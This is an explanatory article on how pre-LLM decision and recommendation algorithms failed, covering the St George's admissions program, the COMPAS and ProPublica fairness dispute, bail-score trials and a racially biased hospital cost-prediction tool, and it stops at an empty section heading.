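# Documented failures of recommendation and decision algorithms before large language models

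## How the earlier systems worked and how their failures came to light

Public bodies and companies used algorithms to make or guide decisions about people long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on huge collections of text to produce more text. Earlier programs scored defendants for judges, picked patients for extra care, flagged benefit claims as suspect and chose the posts, videos and adverts that billions of people saw. Many of these systems failed, and journalists, researchers, courts and official inquiries have documented the failures in detail.

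The earlier systems were decision algorithms and recommender systems. A decision algorithm is a rule or statistical model whose output decides, or helps an official decide, how to treat a person, such as whether to grant them bail or a loan. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or adverts for each user. Recommenders are wrong nearly all the time, but a wrong video wastes only a few seconds of a viewer's time, while a wrong bail score can put someone in jail. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Recommenders are powerful because they are accurate in the aggregate, across millions of people.

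Neither family requires machine learning, the fitting of a statistical model to past examples. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Some institutions turn a written policy into code, as benefits agencies do with eligibility rules. Others fit a model to people's past judgments, so that software grades essays roughly as teachers did. Still others fit a model to outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, and use its predictions to make decisions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that institutions should presume this last practice illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. They compiled seven objections to it and found at least partial evidence for each in all eight applications they studied. Because they chose applications that were consequential and well documented, the result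 doesn't show how often such systems fail in general.

### From a goal to a model

Builders follow much the same steps whatever the method: they choose a target, pick a proxy for it, collect past data, fit a model or write a rule, set a threshold or a ranking, act on the output and collect new data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) identify different sources of harm in this process. They object to the general complaint about "biased data" because it hides which fix will work. In their example, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses smiles more often in women than in men, and improves it by adding photographs of women. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women too low, but adding records of women changes nothing because the records contain other people's ratings of the candidates, and the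 added ratings are biased in the same way.

A model's target is the quantity it predicts or maximises, and choosing one usually means discarding most of what the institution cares about. A university may want students with academic promise, varied interests and leadership, and may also want to weigh need. If it ranks applicants by their predicted grades, it ignores nearly all of that and favours people who take easy classes.

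Most goals are also hard to measure directly, so builders use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Police forces, for example, record arrests. They never see many offences and choose whom to arrest for the ones they do see, so a model that forecasts arrests very well can still be rather bad at forecasting crime. Recommenders use engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. As Narayanan explains, nobody can tell how one post affects a user's satisfaction over the years, but every post in a feed yields an immediate signal of engagement. The signal is crude. If one person in a thousand clicks on an advert showing toenail fungus, the advertising software records a success but not everyone else's disgust. Whether engagement is a bad proxy depends on whose goal it is meant to represent. According to another essay from the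 Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for session length and return visits because they sell that attention to advertisers.

Past data reflect decisions that people were already making. Wang and colleagues cite an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission that rated asthma patients as low risk. Their risk was low because hospitals tended to send them to intensive care, so a hospital that used the score to withhold that care would have removed the reason their risk was low. Similarly, lenders have repayment records only for people who got a loan. Data from one place can also mislead in another. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores US defendants before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there that keep the standard cut-offs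 detain too many people.

Fitting the model also introduces faults. A single formula can work poorly for everyone when the same measurement means different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes whose levels differ across ethnicities and genders. Testing can hide such a weakness. Women with darker skin appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks for face-analysis software, so a product could fail badly on them and still get a good overall score. Hand-written rules avoid these statistical problems, but they require a programmer to decide in advance every fact that will count. The textbook chapter describes an assessor who visited an amputee applying for a state-provided caregiver and entered "none" for the software's question about foot problems.

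### Thresholds and error rates

A model usually produces a score, and someone must decide which scores trigger action. In an invented example, a lender scores 100 people, lends to all of them as a test, and waits a year to see who defaults.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high risk score | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Group A, low risk score | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Group B, high risk score | 6 | 4 | 10 |
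| Group B, low risk score | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Everyone | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Here 36 of 100 people defaulted, or 36%. The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those for whom the outcome does not occur. Of the 64 people who repaid, 16 had high scores, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of people the system misses among those for whom the outcome occurs, here 12 of the 36 defaulters, or 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs, here 24 of 40, or 60%. "The share of wrong accusations" could therefore mean either the share of people who repaid that had high scores (25%) or the share of people with high scores that repaid (40%).

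Scores are calibrated when a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. This lender's scores are calibrated, because a high score corresponds to a 60% chance of default in both groups and a low score to a 20% chance. Even so, the false positive rate is 43% in group A and 11% in group B. Mathematicians have proved that when base rates differ between groups, calibrated but imperfect scores cannot equalise both the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

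Overall accuracy hides all of this. The scores classify 72 of the 100 people correctly, but predicting that everyone will repay would get 64 right. Raising the threshold means rejecting fewer people who would have repaid but accepting more who will default. Wang and colleagues observe that for most applications there is no consensus on how to weigh one error against the other. A recommender ranks a person's options rather than accepting or refusing the person, as a lender does. It narrows the available items to a few hundred candidates, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each, and puts the most likely at the top, so its errors place items too high or too low in the feed.

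### After the output

In ordinary business the lender would refuse the 40 people with high scores, and nobody would learn that 16 of them would have repaid. The lender therefore cannot observe the false positive rate in normal operation, though it is the number that matters most to the people refused.

A correct prediction may also be a poor basis for action. A school may know which students are likely to drop out without knowing which of them it can help. One may be moving to another city, while another is struggling and would respond to tutoring. Sometimes the action changes the outcome. Setting higher bail can make reoffending more likely, and charging more for a loan can make default more likely. For reasons like these, *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) treats introducing a predictive system as a policy change that officials should test against the process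 it replaces.

Officials often decide how to act on an algorithm's score, and developers tend to count on them as a safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it, weakens that safeguard. Officials also use scores in ways that nobody tested, as when a judge consults a tool for predicting future crime when setting the length of a sentence.

The system's outputs then shape the data that its next version learns from, which creates a feedback loop. For example, a factory that watches one group of workers more closely will record more of their mistakes, and the record will seem to justify watching them even more closely. The mathematics of these loops has been studied most in predictive policing.

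### The admissions program at St George's

One of the earliest documented failures began as an attempt to make medical school admissions fairer. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to do the first screening of applications, a stage that eliminated about three-quarters of candidates. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that Franglen hoped to save time and remove the inconsistencies of human assessors. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside human assessors, and the two agreed in 90 to 95% of cases. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

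The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, walked past an office where an administrator was processing applications and asked him to alter one. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, enough for an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. When Collier confronted Franglen, he replied, "It used to be worse". Collier published this recollection 34 years later, but the numbers fit what investigators found. IEEE Spectrum gives the penalties as 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman, which add up to the 18-point gap.

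Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's anti-discrimination body. The commission concluded that the school had discriminated and that the program might have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) stressed in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that the program had introduced no new bias and merely reflected the assessors' own. That is probably mostly right, but the agreement figure cannot prove it. If the program and the panel disagreed on 5 to 10% of 2,000 applicants, they disagreed on 100 to 200 people a year, more than the commission thought the program might have wronged.

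The program's failure went unnoticed for so long because the school's intake looked diverse. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that applicants the program had rejected were later getting in with good grades through clearing, the late round that fills leftover places once exam results are known. Of the school's non-Caucasian students, 37% had entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students.

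Collier describes a confidential memo recording that the administrator raised the discrimination in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep it quiet. According to IEEE Spectrum, internal reviewers identified the rules on names and birthplaces, and Franglen assured them that the effect was marginal. The school maintained that it did not know the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. The school's account is hard to reconcile with the other two, and the memo is evidence against it.

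The consequences were mild. In Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), part of the official record of Parliament, a minister confirms that the commission reported on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission declined to serve a formal non-discrimination notice but recommended that the national form ask applicants their race, so that the racial makeup of those who applied could be compared with that of those who got in. National monitoring began in 1990.

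In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Pre-existing bias is rooted in social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. St George's is a plain example of pre-existing bias. Software that cannot record an amputation has a technical bias, and a risk score acquires an emergent bias when a judge uses it for a purpose its developers never tested.

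### What each kind of evidence can show

Collier's few minutes at the screen were a small audit. An audit tests a system's behaviour against a stated standard, and either insiders or outsiders can carry it out. Changing two facts while holding the rest constant isolates their effect, and anyone with access can repeat the test. Outside audits have had consequences. Wang and colleagues write that many decision systems were shut down once researchers or journalists published how they performed in use. But an audit shows only how a system handles the cases the auditor enters or collects. It seldom reveals why the builders made their choices or what happened to people afterwards, and outsiders cannot begin one without access to the data.

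An official inquiry can find out more about what people knew and why they acted, particularly where the law lets it demand papers and question witnesses. IEEE Spectrum notes that discrimination was common in British universities, but at St George's the commission could point to the rule in the program's code. However, inquiries tend to start after the harm is done, and their terms of reference limit them, often to a single institution.

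Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to internal files. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, and witnesses testify under oath. But lawyers select from this material to win a case, courts may keep much of it sealed, and a settlement can end the case before a judge or jury has weighed the evidence.

Leaks have mattered most for recommender systems because the companies publish so little about their effects. Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform examined the effects of its own algorithms. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, took from the company let outsiders piece together how its feed ranked posts and what its staff had worried about. Leaked documents are good evidence of what a company knew but weaker evidence that its researchers were right, since a slide may report a small survey or a correlation,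 and the leaker chooses what to copy. Official releases are also incomplete. Twitter published its recommendation code in March 2023, and Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found a standard engagement-prediction system. Such code shows which signals count, but nobody can reproduce a feed without the trained model and the users' data.

None of these records shows what would have happened without the algorithm. A randomised experiment can, within limits. Researchers randomly assign users to different feeds, or judges to see or not see a score, and measure the effect by comparing the groups. The limits are greatest for social media. A trial that changes the feeds of some thousands of users for a few weeks doesn't change everyone else's feeds or the habits of the politicians and publishers who write for them. If the harm comes from how a whole platform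 adapts, such a trial may miss it. The most direct experiments also need the platforms' consent, because platforms control the feeds.

Simulations avoid these obstacles because the researcher invents the users. They show that a mechanism could produce a result under stated assumptions. In one of Narayanan's simulations, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, while making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. The exact numbers aren't important to Narayanan, but the result shows that a small adjustment can have a drastic effect in a network of that design. Only a real platform's own data could show whether it behaves the same way.

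## COMPAS: risk scores for criminal defendants

The best-known dispute about fairness in algorithms concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The name is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The US company Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections staff plan the supervision and treatment of offenders. Courts later began using its scores in bail and sentencing decisions.

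Staff fill in a questionnaire from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, count 137 items, from past arrests to how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. According to Northpointe's documentation, the software groups answers into subscales such as criminal involvement and substance abuse, combines these with the person's age and age at first arrest, and converts the total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe, now called equivant, disputes the figure of 137, saying in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of those items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Outsiders cannot check this because the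 company treats the weights as a trade secret.

### The Loomis ruling

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided whether a judge may consult a COMPAS score at sentencing. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report rated him high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also carried a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The trial judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

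Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the scores described groups and not him, and that the tool improperly used his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the report's answers about his criminal record, that a judge could weigh a group-based score alongside facts about the individual, and that ignoring sex would make predictions worse for both men and women. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised questions about racial bias, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

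These limits are hard to apply. The court let judges weigh a score when assessing whether an offender could live safely under supervision, but not when deciding whether to imprison. For a judge choosing between probation and prison, as Loomis's was, those are nearly the same question. The trial judge also reassured the court by stating, after the appeal began to take shape, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, but a judge may sincerely believe that and be wrong.

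### ProPublica's study of Broward County

In May 2016, two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its evidence came from Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates.

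To calculate error rates, the reporters removed people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
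| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. The scores were not very accurate for anyone. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the risk category ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 20% of defendants with a medium or high score for violence were later arrested for a violent crime.

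Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company says the journalists chose statistics that ignored the difference in base rates. It points instead to positive predictive value, the bottom row of the table, which is about 60% for each group. This is the number a judge can use, because a judge doesn't yet know who will reoffend and wants to know how often people with a given score do. Two academics and a court administrator took the company's side in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in *Federal Probation*.

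In its answer, ProPublica accepted that a group with more rearrests would have more people with high scores, but said this was only part of the explanation. It noted that COMPAS had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk categories when 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. This comparison does not by itself show a fault in the scores, because a fixed cut-off can produce the same pattern even when scores are perfectly calibrated. In the invented lending example in the previous section, perfectly calibrated scores flagged 60% of group A when 44% of the group defaulted, and 20% of group B when 28% did.

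ProPublica's better argument came from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. ProPublica's reply confused the two points of view at one point, stating that 45% of Black defendants with higher-risk scores were misclassified. The correct figure is 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. The 45% figure is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest who had higher-risk scores.

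Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending inflated the false positives. ProPublica answered that the company's manual said medium scores attracted more interest from supervising agencies. It added that counting only high scores widened the racial gap, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

### Why the error rates had to differ

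Both sides' main figures were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the equation that connects them. It follows from the definitions of the error rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. If the false negative rate is FNR, the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

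FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Broward figures fit:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor is the group's odds of a new arrest, which adjusting the scores cannot change. If COMPAS had had the overall predictive value of 61.4% and the overall false negative rate of 37.4% for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. When base rates differ between groups and predictive values are equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

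A developer can choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same predictive value for both groups and lowered its false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. Using a different cut-off for each race would reduce accuracy less. She thought that allowing predictive values to differ might be the best choice in some cases, and even quite small differences would allow much closer error rates.

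She also showed how the gap could affect sentences. If every defendant with a medium or high score got 12 months more than a defendant with a low score, the average sentence among people who would not reoffend would be about two and a half months longer for Black defendants than for white defendants, because the false positive rates are 21 percentage points apart.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on a cut-off. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group. People who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

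A few lines of algebra show why. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of those who reoffend and b the average score of those who do not. Then p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). If a and b are the same in both groups, p/(1 − p) is too, so the base rates must be equal. The rearrangement fails only if a is 1, in which case b must be 0 and the scores predict perfectly. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result holds for any scores, whether they come from software or a judge's private estimates.

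### What each side has to defend

Northpointe has to defend calibration and equal predictive value as the right test of fairness. The best argument for calibration is that without it, judges would have a reason to treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently. But the company must also defend the consequence that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk. It called this disparity a natural consequence of unbiased scoring, which explains the gap but doesn't show that courts should accept it. COMPAS also failed to meet the company's standard for men and women in Broward County. Within two years, 61% of the men rated high risk had reoffended but only 48% of the women, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

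ProPublica has to defend equal error rates, on the principle that someone who would stay out of trouble should not run a greater risk of jail because other members of their racial group are arrested more often. But to equalize error rates, courts would have to use different cut-offs for different races, or scores that mean different things depending on race. A court might then detain a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same chance of rearrest.

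Which drawback is worse depends on what a high score leads to. A false positive does little harm if the result is drug treatment or help finding work, and calibrated scores direct that help to the people most likely to need it. But when a high score leads to jail, false positives are people jailed who would not have reoffended, and ProPublica's measure counts them directly. Its figures therefore describe a serious harm, although they do not prove that Northpointe built a racially biased formula.

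### How far to trust the data

Researchers used ProPublica's published data for three years before anyone reported a basic mistake in them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the two-year file should have excluded people assessed after 1 April 2014, because the records ended in spring 2016, too early to follow them for two years. The reporters had removed those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Removing those 998 people lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

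The mistake hardly affects the racial gap in error rates. False positive rates stay the same, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the extra 998 all had one. False negative rates barely change, because the extra people had scores much like those of the other reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the predictive values from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which means that nearly half of the people COMPAS placed in its higher-risk categories had no new arrest. The base rates also fall, to 43% and 30%, but they are still unequal, so the mathematical conflict remains.

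Even in a corrected file, an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants counted as false positives probably did reoffend without getting caught. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study from Elements of Data Science that reproduces ProPublica's results, points out that prosecutors' decisions also affect who faces a new charge.

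This matters for Northpointe's defence in particular. Suppose Black and white defendants with a score of 6 are equally likely to be arrested again, but police catch a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffend. Then a smaller share of the Black defendants reoffend, and the same score exaggerates their risk. Scores calibrated to arrests may therefore misstate the risk of crime, and the Broward records cannot show by how much.

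### Secrecy, wrong inputs and simpler models

Barenstein could find ProPublica's mistake because the data were public, but defendants cannot check the COMPAS formula because it is secret. Rudin and colleagues argue that this secrecy is a more urgent problem than the choice between definitions of fairness. Clerks make typing errors, and at an error rate of 1%, a form with 137 items would contain more than one on average. Rudin and colleagues give the example of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after his COMPAS score was calculated from a form with a wrong answer. He found the mistake afterwards but could not show that it had changed his score, because he didn't know the formula. His case exposes a weakness in the Wisconsin court's reasoning that defendants can protect themselves by checking the answers.

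The same researchers found people in Broward who had long criminal records but the lowest possible scores. One man with a record of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery scored 1. Nothing in the published documentation explained scores this low, so the researchers suspected that some inputs were missing or incorrect. They could not confirm this without the formula.

Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later conduct. Rudin and her co-authors also objected that this model assumed a straight-line relationship with age, whereas COMPAS scores seemed to fall steeply with age among young defendants and more slowly among older ones. ProPublica's published model actually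 sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), but bands that wide leave large age differences uncorrected, and race and age were correlated in the data.

Rudin and her co-authors subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from the COMPAS score and found that adding race barely helped to predict the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were known. This conclusion is tentative because they had none of the defendants' answers about work, education or drugs. In a more informative test, a model that used only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so a large gap in error rates can arise without secret or complicated inputs.

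Simple models also seem to predict as well as COMPAS. In *Science Advances* in January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, as did a model with two variables, age and number of previous convictions. equivant objected that the study had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had not validated its own model on an independent sample. The first objection reduces the difference in the number of inputs but doesn't change the accuracy figures. The second matters less because Rudin and her co-authors cite work on several datasets in which simple, public models did as well as complicated ones. Courts therefore appear to have gained little accuracy by using a secret model.

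### What judges do with the scores

Supporters of risk scores hoped that judges would release more people without an increase in crime and would treat racial groups more equally. Many jurisdictions adopted the tools for these reasons. According to *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023), about 34.2 million people live in counties that use just one of them, Virginia's pretrial tool. But judges can ignore a score, so its accuracy is a poor guide to its effect.

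There is some evidence that COMPAS labels influenced decisions in Broward. Barenstein reports that the economist Bo Cowgill compared defendants near the boundaries between risk categories and found a noticeable effect on pretrial decisions. Defendants just above and just below a boundary should be much alike, so a sharp difference in how courts treat them suggests that the label caused it.

Randomised trials give stronger evidence, though the main ones tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rather than COMPAS. The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. It also gives the judge a recommendation based on local policy. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received the PSA for an essentially random selection of bail hearings.

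The judge's decisions moved somewhat closer to the PSA's recommendations, but the number of cases with cash bail hardly changed. Counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) show that the judge imposed cash bail in 238 cases without the PSA and 243 with it. Cases in which the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation fell from 89 to 70, while those in which the two agreed on cash bail rose from 149 to 173.

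A larger trial in four Utah counties found a clearer shift towards leniency. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases in which judges made the first decision about bail from written files, without a hearing. Judges who saw the PSA required no cash bail in 23.6% of cases, compared with 18.3% for judges who did not. Each group had nearly 5,000 cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Judges who saw the PSA were still much stricter than its recommendations, requiring cash bail from 72% of the defendants for whom it recommended none.

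The extra leniency did not clearly increase crime. Combining the paper's figures for each type of decision gives an overall rearrest rate of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Utah judges may have responded more than the judge in Dane County because they had less other information. In Dane County a prosecutor sometimes added details at the hearing, while in Utah nobody spoke for either side.

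Neither trial tested COMPAS or showed that a risk score helps judges pick the right people to release. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates only what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, so a judge cannot use it to identify defendants whose behaviour bail would change.

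## Two hospital prediction tools: care management and sepsis alerts

Hospitals, like judges deciding on bail, use risk scores that do not show whom an intervention would help. Many US health systems run care management programmes, which offer patients with complicated illnesses support from specially trained nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive and scarce, and health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, so they buy software to find those patients.

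One widely used product identified the most expensive patients instead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed that the product understated the needs of Black patients, because less money was spent on their care than on the care of equally sick white patients. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The paper did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

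### A score calibrated for cost

Unlike the reporters who studied COMPAS, Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs and target as well as its scores and the patients' later medical records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured under contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care.

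The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the current year. It also used age and sex, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

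Black and white patients with the same score had similar health care costs afterward. In the top 5% of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The score was therefore calibrated for cost and would have passed the fairness test that Northpointe applied to COMPAS.

The care management score was not calibrated for illness, as Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe anaemia and higher HbA1c, the blood marker for diabetes. HbA1c levels differ across ethnic groups regardless, so that gap alone would be weak evidence, but the diagnoses and blood pressure readings also indicate worse health.

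Equally sick patients had different costs because they received different amounts of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: even insured patients may lack transport or childcare, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. The hospital's records could not show how much each reason contributed.

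On average, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Their average score was also slightly higher, so comparing average costs and scores would not have shown that the software put them at a disadvantage.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, each have four chronic conditions. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Denise works shifts and has no car, so she misses many appointments, and her care costs $8,000 a year. The software predicts that each woman's care will cost the same next year as last year, and both predictions are correct.

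If the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, Carol gets a nurse and Denise does not. Denise would need six conditions to get the score that Carol gets with four, which is why Black patients in the real data were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't help, because last year's bills already reflect the difference in access. A more accurate model wouldn't help either, because the predictions in this example are already perfect. If the software predicted the number of conditions instead, the two women would have the same score.

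### What happened when researchers changed the target

To measure the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill regardless of race. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This became the study's best-known result, but no hospital could expect a better product to achieve it, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was trying to predict. The figures also describe patients who were selected automatically, many of whom never enrolled.

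The researchers got a more realistic estimate by retraining the model with three different targets. They built the three models in the same way, using a random two-thirds of the data for training and the remaining third for testing. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
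|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none was far behind on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group varied much more. It was nearly twice as high when the model predicted chronic conditions instead of total costs, although none of the models used race. A developer who compared only the models' overall accuracy would have had little reason to notice this difference.

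Developers had reasons to predict cost. Insurers already record it, and in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* Obermeyer calls it an efficient summary of a person's health needs. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used products by how well they predicted cost. Care management programmes are also partly meant to save money, but they work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs.

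Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who finally enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the number enrolled from each score band but picked the patients at random, 18.3% would have been Black, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%, so doctors could have done more to correct the scores they were given.

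### The developer's response

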